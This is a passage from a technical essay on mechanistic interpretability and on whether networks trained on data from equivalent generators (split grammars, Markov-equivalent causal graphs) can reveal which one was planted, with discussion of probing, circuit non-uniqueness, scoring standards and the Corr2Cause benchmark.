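- In linear regression, half of the training problems used only the first half of the input features. When a simple and a complex solution both fitted the examples exactly, the transformer's predictions were closer to the simple one.
- In a test with PCFGs, the simple grammars were complex ones in which two of the rules had probability zero. The transformer's predictions matched the simple grammar when the text came from one.
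- GPT-4 received examples that fitted two rules, one that copied the first bit of the input and one that took the majority of three other bits. On new inputs where the rules disagreed, it mostly copied the first bit.

Bayes' rule explains the result for Markov chains. With V symbols and a text of length T, the log-probability of the text under chains of order s is approximately

(log-probability under the best-fitting chain) − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) ln T.

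The subtracted term penalizes the number of free probabilities, Vˢ(V − 1). With three symbols and a text of length 300, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and a penalty of about 17, while an order-3 chain has 54 and a penalty of about 154. If both fit about equally well, the order-1 chain scores much higher. A randomly chosen order-3 chain would almost never behave like an order-1 chain, so a text that looks like the output of an order-1 chain is evidence for the simpler type.

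This penalty does not help choose between equivalent generators of the same size, such as X → Y and Y → X, or the left-branching and right-branching grammars.

In these experiments, the preference for simplicity also depended on including simple chains in the training mixture. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains, the transformers kept using order-3 statistics on order-1 sequences. Training itself might lead to the simplest of several equivalent generators, but the experiments test only how a trained network interprets a new text.

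Suppose it does, and consider a class with one simple generator and two complex ones. If experimenters plant the simple one 80% of the time and each complex one 10% of the time, and the extractor returns them with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, its average success is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.73.

The extractor's 73% success rate is more than twice the 1/3 it could achieve if the experimenters planted all three generators equally often. If they planted only one of the complex generators, the rate would fall to 5%, even though the distribution of corpora would be the same. The 73% therefore measures how well the extractor's preference matches the experimenters', and the data contribute nothing to the choice among the three.

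If the generators behind real data tend to be simple, an extractor that prefers simplicity will still be right more often than one that guesses at random. Scientists rely on a similar preference when they choose between theories. A testbed can't show whether real generators tend to be simple, because its experimenters decided how often to plant simple ones. The evidence would have to come from outside the testbed, for example from cases in which later interventions revealed the true causal graph.

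A preference for simple models must also specify how to measure simplicity. For the ring of four tokens, the smallest HMM has four states and the smallest GHMM has three dimensions. An extractor that minimises dimensions would therefore return a three-dimensional GHMM instead of the planted HMM.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Networks with equally good predictions can differ in other ways, so a network that has learned the distribution perfectly may contain more than the distribution. Indistinguishability therefore doesn't rule out that the network contains the planted generator.

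*Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a PCFG whose strings follow two rules: the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The prompt *abaa* already breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the training data, and a network's response to it has no effect on the loss. The network must still respond somehow, and it could keep to the first rule by continuing with *bb*.

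Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on this grammar and gave them eight-symbol prompts that broke the second rule. On average over 20 training runs, 43.7% of the completions had equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s, compared with none before training. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term that encouraged the first rule in one and discouraged it in the other. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the ordinary model, but they followed the first rule at very different rates.

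The same can happen with prompts that are merely rare. Reizinger and colleagues study a mixture of hidden Markov models that is known to support in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They prove that another distribution can be arbitrarily close to this mixture and still give wrong answers after long prompts of examples. Such prompts are so improbable that errors on them barely change the average loss.

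A trained network can therefore have properties that its training distribution doesn't determine. These come from the architecture, the optimiser, the initial weights and the particular sample of data, and may make the network resemble one equivalent generator more than another. The indistinguishability argument allows for this, because P(M | D) can favour some networks over others. It requires only that P(M | D) doesn't depend on which generator produced the corpus D.

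## Whether a network's internals favour one of several equivalent generators

Two grammars can generate the same sentences, yet a speaker may follow only one of them. Philosophers and linguists argued about whether this idea makes sense long before anyone trained a network on a grammar.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English, one from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other from a modern grammar. Both grammars generate the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Quine calls a rule *fitting* if it describes someone's behaviour, and *guiding* if the person knows the rule, can state it and follows it. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit native speakers of English, who mostly can't state any rules, so on this definition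 neither grammar guides them.

Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar, which would make it right and its equivalents wrong. Quine was open to the idea but asked what evidence could support it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Speakers' judgments about which sentences are acceptable can't decide between the grammars, because both allow the same sentences. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help either, because nobody has said what would make a division real. The evidence would have to come from speakers' other dispositions, such as which transformations of a sentence they accept or which inferences they draw.

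### Causal structure as evidence

Gareth Evans answered this in 1981 with a tiny language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of the language has 100 rules, one for each sentence. Another has 20, one for each name and each predicate. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, but they suggest different patterns in how a speaker would lose the ability to understand them. If a single internal state lies behind every use of a name, a speaker whose state is damaged loses all ten sentences containing that name at once. A speaker with 100 separate associations could lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine. The order in which people acquire sentences offers similar evidence.

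Martin Davies developed this into an account on which a speaker tacitly knows a theory if the causes of the speaker's abilities mirror the theory's derivations, so that sentences derived from a common rule also have a common cause. He also added evidence from revision. If a speaker discovers that a name refers to someone else, and the meanings of all ten sentences change together, the sentences probably depend on one state.

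Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this standard. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that transformers can, and that preliminary evidence suggests some do. In one experiment Budding cites, Meng and colleagues edited a language model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. One edit changed several answers, as Davies's account would predict if those answers share a cause.

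### Hidden symbols that a probe can read

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the structure of a planted grammar inside GPT-2. To find the hidden symbol above a word, their probe takes linear readouts of the last layer's activations at every position in the string and adds them up, with weights that depend only on the positions. They also trained the same probes on a network with random weights. On their hardest grammar, the probes identified the right symbol this often:

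| Level | Trained, relative positions | Trained, fixed attention | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the words) | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 95.8% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 93.2% | 59.1% |
| 2 (just below the root) | 93.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

The untrained network did better than the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common symbols, probably because the words and their positions already carry some information. Training added 25 to 50 percentage points, so most of the structure at the middle levels was readable only after training.

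Attention ran mainly between the last words of neighbouring phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence that the networks compute these symbols by something like dynamic programming. This standard parsing method works out which stretches of words form which hidden symbols, then combines neighbouring stretches into larger ones.

But the fixed-attention network can't direct its attention in this way, because each of its heads averages over the same number of preceding tokens whatever the string contains. It predicted slightly less well than the network with relative positions, but probes recovered the hidden symbols from it just as accurately. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show which mechanism a network uses.

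A probe of this kind also needs one correct label for every word. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote fifteen more grammars that allow rules with a single symbol on the right. In ten of them, strings can have several trees, so most words have no unique label. The networks learned these ten grammars well, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not probe them. For the other five, they allowed only one symbol per level to have a single-symbol rule. They parsed a few strings from each candidate grammar and replaced the grammar if the parses were not unique. The probes worked again on the final five grammars.

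### A unique parse is not a unique grammar

A string with only one tree under the planted grammar can have a different tree under an equivalent grammar. Take a rule that turns A into B C D. One can split it into two rules with two parts each, in either of two ways:

```
Planted            Right split        Left split

    A                  A                  A
  / | \               / \                / \
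 B  C  D             B   R              L   D
                        / \            / \
                       C   D          B   C
```

R and L are new symbols that occur nowhere else, and each has a single rule with probability 1. If A turned into B C D with probability 1/3, it now turns into B R in one new grammar and into L D in the other, still with probability 1/3. The extra step multiplies the probability by 1, so every string keeps its probability. Every string also keeps its number of trees, because each planted tree corresponds to exactly one tree in each of the new grammars. A grammar that passes the filter for unique parses would still pass after the split.

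Each three-part rule can stay whole or split in either direction, so a grammar with 20 such rules has 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) versions that generate the same distribution.

The splits add labels above some of the words:

| Words under | Planted grammar | Right split | Left split |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B, A | B, A | B, L, A |
| C | C, A | C, R, A | C, L, A |
| D | D, A | D, R, A | D, A |

A, B, C and D cover the same words in all three grammars, so probes for these symbols would be exactly as accurate if the experimenters had planted either of the splits. Only probes for R and L could distinguish the grammars.

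Allen-Zhu and Li took their labels from the planted grammar, so they did not look for R or L, but probes for both might well succeed. Anyone who knows the planted tree can add R or L mechanically, so activations that determine the planted tree also determine the new labels. When the network has read the words under B and C and has to predict those under D, it has just finished an L according to the left split and is halfway through an R according to the right split. Both labels describe the same situation, and the correct predictions are the same. A linear probe might still recover one label more easily than the other, which would be evidence about how the network stores the information.

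Allen-Zhu and Li's layered design excludes both splits. In their grammars, all the symbols that a rule produces belong to the next level down, whereas the right split puts B one level below A, and C and D two levels below. This restriction is part of what makes the representation "canonical", but the experimenters impose it and nothing in the strings requires it. Allen-Zhu and Li also note that a parser can break three-part rules into two-part ones in exponentially many ways, and they consider it nearly impossible to identify the specific procedure that a transformer has learned.

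### Evidence that could favour one grammar

Attention patterns might favour one of the splits. To build A from B and R, a parser at the last word of D has to look back past C to the last word of B. To build A from L and D, it only has to look back to the end of the neighbouring part. Allen-Zhu and Li found that attention between phrase ends weakens as the number of intervening phrases grows, which fits the split into L and D better. This is weak evidence, because a transformer can also pass information along in several steps.

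A test modelled on Davies's revision criterion would be more direct. Suppose the planted grammar also has the rule G → F C D. A right-split grammar can then use R in both places, with A → B R and G → F R, without changing the strings' probabilities. Experimenters could train the network further on a few strings in which A ends in D C instead of C D, then check whether G's ending also changes. If it does, the network probably produces both endings with one mechanism, as the grammar with the shared R would suggest. The new strings lie outside the original distribution, so the equivalence of the grammars doesn't determine the result in advance. But further training can create new mechanisms, so experimenters would want to confirm the result by intervening on the original network's activations.

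In Parley's 2026 testbed, the planted generator has eight top symbols with 18 rules each, and is equivalent to a generator with a single top symbol and all 144 rules. Late in training, probes could identify which of the eight symbols was at the top. This result does not distinguish between the two generators, because a linear probe could also identify the symbol in a network that had a separate signal for each of the 144 rules, by adding up the 18 signals in each group.

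The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained in 2026 on five hidden-state machines at once are a clearer example. One joint machine and five separate machines describe the data equally well, but the activations had only about as many dimensions as are needed to track the machines separately. A network's internals can therefore favour one of two equivalent descriptions. To meet Davies's standard, researchers would also need to show that disturbing the representation of one machine changes only the predictions about that machine.

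### Searching a whole network

In large networks, researchers can test only a few hypotheses about the mechanism, so they might miss one that fits better. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Many formulas compute this function, including these two:

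```
(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)
```

Méloux and colleagues found 56 formulas shallow enough for a network with three layers of computation to implement. The formulas all compute the same function, just as equivalent grammars generate the same strings, and the aim is to find out which one the network uses.

The circuit-first search ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, it then listed every way of reading the neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

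Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from two formulas and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested candidate neurons with interchange interventions, which copy a value from one run of the network into another. In the first formula above, for example, the intermediate value "a AND b" is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 1). If we run the formula on (1, 1) but replace that value with the one from (0, 1), the output changes from 0 to 1. If certain neurons represent "a AND b", replacing their activations with those from the (0, 1) run should change the network's output in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the formula agree. Both formulas could be matched to neurons with 100% accuracy, in 159 different ways in total.

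The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

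These counts exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and they count two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection. A network with some redundancy will contain many such near-copies. Two different formulas that both score perfectly in the same network are stronger evidence of conflict, because they have different intermediate steps.

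### Maps that fit untrained networks

Researchers rarely expect one neuron to stand for one variable, so they usually look for an alignment map. This is a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if this map can be any reversible function.

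Sutter and colleagues proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations identify the input, so the map can look up the value that the algorithm would compute for that input and write it into the chosen coordinates. When an intervention changes those coordinates, the map can select activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. They describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

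The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in experiments flexible maps also fitted networks that couldn't. In one task, the model read sentences in which one person gives something to another and had to name the recipient. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the two names appeared in the same order the second time. Flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, the fit was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

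Flexible maps also removed differences between layers. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps fitted the tested algorithms much less well in the third layer than in the first, which might suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find early in the network. Flexible maps fitted the algorithms almost perfectly in all three layers.

One algorithm, which copied the first vector and did the rest in a single step, failed, staying near 50% with every map tried. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their map was too small for this algorithm, since the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that training will find it.

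### Neuron groups in language models

Pretrained language models are too large for Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive search, but researchers can search small parts of them completely. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for groups of twelve neurons in three models of one to two billion parameters each.

The models answered questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, for example, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was France. One model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Across the three models, this kind of replacement changed the preferred answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of twelve random neurons never did.

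Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough, and sometimes a single one was. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer:

| Model | Cases that the full group changed | Cases with separate subsets that each sufficed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after looking at some of the data.

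These results are weaker evidence of multiple mechanisms than those from small networks. Changing either of two groups of neurons can be enough to change an answer even if a single mechanism produced it, just as cutting a wire at either of two points stops the same current. Yavuz studied groups of neurons rather than whole circuits, and only in a few cases. Copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the original answer considerably, so part of the effect is disruption. However, Yavuz cites earlier work that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each of which reproduced the model's behaviour.

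Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without containing the information it seems to contain. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting twelve selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons produced a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign that they held information about the particular country.

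### Ways to narrow the choice

Sutter and colleagues' theorem depends on unlimited maps, so one response is to limit them. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps fitted poorly at first and improved as the model became more accurate, while the most flexible maps fitted as well before the model had learned anything as they did afterwards. Linear maps therefore seem more informative, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes solved the task more accurately than the model itself, which suggests that even they can contribute to the solution.

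Requiring maps to generalise to new cases also excludes some of the empty fits. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the flexible map failed on the new names, as a map that had memorised its training examples would. Methods should also fail on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this check and takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analyses detected social emotions in a dead fish. It calls comparison with a randomised network a low bar and distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. The method may be too flexible, in which case researchers should restrict the explanations they allow, or the network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient, in which case they need more targeted interventions.

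Simplicity is another possible criterion, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their networks. They ask whether one should reject an entirely different explanation only because it has one more node. Counting symbols and rules also can't separate the left and right split grammars, which have equal numbers of each. The planted grammar has one fewer symbol and one fewer rule than either split, but it has a longer rule, and a limit of two symbols on the right-hand side of a rule would exclude it.

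In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an interpretation, without first specifying what that interpretation is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own original more closely than those of the other network. The score is 1 if a variant is equally likely to be closer to either network, and 0 if it is always closer to its own original.

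They tried this on a task with a known answer: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution scored high. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 when compared with each other but only 0.01 with counting solutions. All the networks solved the task with at least 96% accuracy, so the method detected differences in how they solved it.

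A similar experiment could address the split grammars. Researchers could build one network that parses with L and another that parses with R, then see which one a trained network resembles. The result would depend on the method's assumptions. The method compares activations by linear maps, and for models not built by hand, researchers first have to find a circuit to know which components they can change. If several circuits fit, the choice among them could affect the score. The trained network might also resemble neither hand-built network.

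### One true mechanism or a useful description

Some of this disagreement is about what an explanation is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes much research on mechanisms as a form of scientific realism, which seeks the one true algorithm a network runs. It favours a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a simplified model that answers a chosen range of questions about the network. On this view, researchers should state the questions in advance, measure how often the explanation answers them correctly, and report their uncertainty.

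A pragmatist can accept both the left and right splits, since they work equally well for predicting which words the network will produce next. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. However, one split may be better at predicting what happens after someone edits the network's rule for C D, which would be a reason to prefer it.

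The realist can reply that Davies's criterion gives the question a factual answer, even if nobody needs to know it, because the endings of A and G either depend on a common cause inside the network or they don't. This seems right for that example, but a single grammar may not match all the causes in a network. Davies thought that such descriptions were only approximately true of neural networks. A network could use a shared mechanism for A and G with common words and separate mechanisms with rare words, in which case neither grammar would describe it exactly.

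A description good enough for controlling a network may not be enough for learning about the world. Someone deciding whether to irrigate a field needs to know whether irrigation affects the harvest, which a faithful model of the network's computations does not by itself establish.

### What the network computes and what generated its data

Even if closer inspection showed that a network parses with the left split, it would not show that the experimenters had planted the left-split grammar. R and L each have only one rule, so a sampling program makes no random choice when it expands them. If the program uses the same random numbers for all three grammars, it produces the same strings in the same order. Training from the same initial weights, with the same order of examples, then gives identical networks. No inspection, however close, can reveal which of the three grammars the experimenters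 wrote, so the 1/m bound still holds.

Shai and colleagues wrote their generator as five machines, and their transformers represented five separate processes. If they had written it as one joint machine, the tokens would have had the same distribution, and the transformers would have been just as likely to represent the processes separately. The preference for separate processes came from the architecture and the training.

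Quine's schoolboys, by contrast, each learned explicit rules from a textbook, so finding the rules that guided a boy would also reveal which textbook his school had used. Experimenters can put a network in this position by training it on bracketed strings or labelled trees, which differ between the grammars. A network trained only on plain strings is more like a child who hears sentences but never sees the rules behind them.

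People have sometimes learned a different structure from the one their elders used. English once had the word *napron*. Some listeners heard *a napron* as *an apron*, and their version eventually became standard. Examining such a listener's mind might have revealed a real and consistent preference for *an apron*, but that preference would have been a poor guide to the speaker's grammar. A plural such as *two naprons* could have corrected the listener, whereas no string can correct a learner when two grammars give every string the same probability.

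## What counts as correct recovery

Suppose researchers plant the chain X → Y → Z, train a network on its data, and get X ← Y ← Z from their extractor. One could call this a failure, because both arrows point the wrong way. One could also call it a success, because the two chains can produce exactly the same data. The score depends on what the researchers require the extractor to return. They could require:

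- the planted generator, up to renaming of hidden symbols
- any generator in its equivalence class
- the equivalence class itself
- an agreed simplest form
- correct answers to every question on which the whole class agrees
- the structure that the network computes with, whatever the experimenters planted

### Six standards for one chain and one grammar

The table below applies these standards to the reversed chain and to a similar grammar case. In the grammar case, the planted grammar generates strings of *a*'s by right branching, with S → a S at probability 1/4 and S → a at 3/4. The extractor returns the left-branching version.

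The equivalence classes depend on the family. For the chain, the family is all causal graphs over X, Y and Z without hidden common causes. For the grammar, it is all PCFGs that use only the rules S → a S, S → S a and S → a. These rules add each extra *a* on the left or the right, and only the total probability of adding one affects the distribution over strings.

| Standard | Correct answer for the chain | Score of X ← Y ← Z | Correct answer for the grammar | Score of the left-branching grammar |
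|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted generator | X → Y → Z | Fail | S → a S with probability 1/4 | Fail |
| Any equivalent generator | Either chain, or the fork X ← Y → Z | Pass | Any division of the 1/4 between S → a S and S → S a | Pass |
| Whole class | X — Y — Z, which excludes a collider | Fail | "The two rules have a total probability of 1/4" | Fail |
| Agreed simplest form | The chain with arrows in alphabetical order | Fail | The grammar whose rules all start with a word | Fail |
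| Shared answers | "X and Z are independent given Y" and so on | Pass | "*aaa* has probability 3/64" and so on | Pass |
| Network's own structure | Depends on the network | Unknown | Depends on the network | Unknown |

Renaming applies only to hidden symbols. X, Y and Z are observed variables, so their names are fixed. Otherwise, swapping the names X and Z would turn the reversed chain into the planted one.

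If an extractor is tested on only one planted graph, recovering that graph shows little, because the extractor may favour it regardless of the data. A failure is just as hard to interpret, because an extractor that recovered everything in the data could still return the wrong member of the equivalence class.

If any equivalent generator counts as correct, a failure is more informative. An extractor that returned X → Y ← Z would have the independences wrong, so the network, the extractor or the amount of data must be at fault. A pass shows that the extractor found a generator with the right distribution. But an ordinary causal discovery method might find one directly from the corpus, so researchers should run such a method for comparison before crediting the network.

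An extractor that returns the whole class also shows its users what remains undetermined. From the answer X — Y — Z, they can see that setting X might not change Z, which they could not see from a single directed chain. For causal graphs, a short program can convert any member of a class into the partly directed graph that represents all of them. An extractor may therefore fail this standard only because it claimed too much by returning a single graph. For grammars, nobody has a conversion that works in general.

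An agreed simplest form works well for deterministic automata, which have a unique minimal version. The chains and the fork are equally simple, so the alphabetical rule in the table is arbitrary. A pass shows only that the extractor found the right equivalence class and followed the convention. If researchers convert the extractor's output to the agreed form themselves before comparing it, this standard is the same as accepting any equivalent generator.

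Scoring the answers that the whole class shares allows partial credit, and each failure points to a particular mistake. Researchers still have to decide how to treat questions on which the class disagrees, such as whether setting Z would change X. The reversed chain, which implies that it would, passes if they leave these questions out and fails if they require the extractor to decline to answer them.

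The network's structure can differ from every member of the planted generator's class. Bhattamishra and colleagues' 26-state automaton for Parity fails every standard based on the planted language, but it predicted the network's errors well. An extractor that returned the correct two-state automaton for the language would have described the network badly.

### Whether to demand the planted generator

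The best argument for requiring extractors to recover the planted generator, rather than an equivalent one, is that people usually want the true generator. A graph that fits past harvests doesn't help a farmer decide whether to irrigate if its arrows point the wrong way. If testbeds accept equivalent graphs, researchers may come to trust extractors whose output would lead the farmer to a bad decision.

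An exact match is easy to score and hard to manipulate. Researchers who also accept equivalent answers have to choose a family of generators, and they could choose it after seeing the results so that a disappointing output counts as equivalent. They might also call two grammars equivalent because no sampled string distinguished them, even though a longer string would have.

When an equivalence class contains several graphs, no extractor can reliably identify the planted one from the data, so requiring an exact match rewards guessing. If experimenters plant only X → Y → Z, an extractor that always returns this chain scores 100%, and one that correctly returns X — Y — Z scores zero. Researchers who use this score to improve their extractors will select for guesses that match their own habits in planting graphs. Causal discovery has already had this problem. Some methods did well because simulated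 variables tend to have higher variance further down the causal order.

The farmer's needs are a reason to change the testbed, because a stricter score adds no information about the arrows' directions. Experimenters who want extractors to recover directions can add marked interventions or restrict the mechanisms until the class has one member. The planted generator is then the only correct answer, so it is fair to require it. Otherwise, the score should depend only on what the evidence can determine.

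### Testing whether a network merges the right prefixes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a deterministic automaton as recovered if a network trained on its data can generate exactly the strings that the automaton allows. They say a network can generate a string if it gives each of the string's tokens a probability above a cutoff, which was 0.01 in their main experiment.

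A network that always predicts valid next tokens meets this definition, but one that nearly always does so may have learned almost nothing. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into any of seven columns that still has room, until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

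Two tests of correct recovery are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states. It compares the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of the prefixes with the continuations that the network allows after only one. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

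The distinction test has nothing to measure for two states that no continuation distinguishes, so it needs a minimal automaton.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions such as "east, north". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on three kinds of route between intersections: shortest paths, shortest paths under randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. Two common tests gave high scores, and the new ones mostly did not:

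| Training routes | Valid next turns | Probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The errors mattered when the researchers forced detours. Without detours, the transformer trained on shortest paths produced a valid route in 99% of cases. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The transformer trained on random walks still produced valid routes in 74% of cases when each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced.

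Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk transformer's routes. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether scattered errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to correct routes and got a map much closer to the real one.

The low recall for shortest paths may be partly due to the corpus rather than the model. Shortest-path data never contain a legal but longer route, so a perfect predictor of those data would assign such routes zero probability and miss many real distinctions. The street map is therefore the wrong target for testing how well the model learned its training distribution. The lack of longer routes doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the shortest way onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

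The tests gave similar results for Othello and seating puzzles. A transformer trained on artificial games of Othello did well on both tests, and one trained on championship games did poorly. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in which the clues fixed the full arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21. The language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier.

All these scores depend only on which strings are possible. Any network would score the same against two automata that accept the same strings, so it loses no points for failing to match the one the experimenters chose.

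### Causal claims that every equivalent graph supports

The Corr2Cause benchmark applies the strict version of scoring by shared answers to causal graphs. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated its 207,972 questions, about graphs with two to six variables, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, with or without conditioning on others, and rules out hidden variables. It also gives a causal claim to judge, such as "A directly causes B". The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph of the Markov equivalence class.

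Each pair of variables has six types of claim. Either variable may be a direct or an indirect cause of the other, and the two may have a common cause or a common effect. Three variables form three pairs, so there are 18 claims for each class.

For the class of X → Y → Z, none of the 18 claims is valid. Eleven, such as "X directly causes Z", are false in all three graphs. The other seven, such as "X directly causes Y", are true in some graphs and false in others. Three of these seven are true in the planted chain: X directly causes Y, Y directly causes Z, and X indirectly causes Z. An extractor that returned this chain would wrongly count those three as valid and get 15 of the 18 right. Returning the reversed chain or the fork would give the same score, because three claims are true in each of those graphs too. Only an extractor that counted no claims as valid would get all 18 right.

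Arrow directions count toward correct recovery when the data determine them. The benchmark has 90 claims about three variables, of which three (3.33%) are valid. All three describe the collider A → C ← B: A directly causes C, B directly causes C, and A and B have a common effect.

Corr2Cause gives the same label to claims that are false in every graph consistent with the data and to claims that the data leave open. This is a weakness in a measure of recovery, because a model that confused the two would lose no points. A testbed could instead use three labels: true in every consistent graph, false in every consistent graph, and undetermined.

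### Scores on Corr2Cause

Jin and colleagues found that 17 language models did little better than chance. Fine-tuning helped, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the claims. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) describes the same weakness and reports that models that reason at length before answering do better.

Newer scores come from Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*. They report F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

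| Model | Asked directly | With an external search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | — |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.8 | 92.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.2 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 92.0 | — |

When asked directly, GLM-5.1 correctly labeled only 37.5% of the claims in Jin and colleagues' dataset. Because 81% of the claims are invalid, rejecting every claim would have been more accurate, and most of the model's errors must have been claims it accepted without enough support.

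Roy and Parbhoo describe a test set of 7,524 questions, while the original has 1,162, so their scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. They also did not test the strongest closed models of 2026. A model that can write and run code could easily get a perfect score with a short program, because the labels follow from the listed correlations by a known procedure.

In the external search, the language model proposes several candidate graphs. A separate program then picks questions such as "Does Z change if someone sets X?" and uses the model's answers to update the probability of each graph. The search involves no actual interventions, although Roy and Parbhoo present it as a way to tell equivalent graphs apart by intervention. The model gets the same list of correlations whether a chain or a fork produced them, so its answers can't depend on which one did. The search can still score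 well because the correct labels don't depend on which graph produced the correlations either.

Verma and Pearl's theorem shows that a chain and a fork are Markov equivalent, and Jin and colleagues' rule gives them the same labels. Roy and Parbhoo, however, state that the two graphs are not equivalent and need opposite labels. If a benchmark did assign opposite labels to identical questions, no model could average more than 50% on them.

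Their own extension of the benchmark, with 7 to 24 variables, has a different fault. Every claim in it is invalid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would score 100%. GLM-5.1 with the external search scored 83.2%. A test of recovery has to include claims that the data support, so that a program can't pass by rejecting every claim.

### When equivalence can be checked

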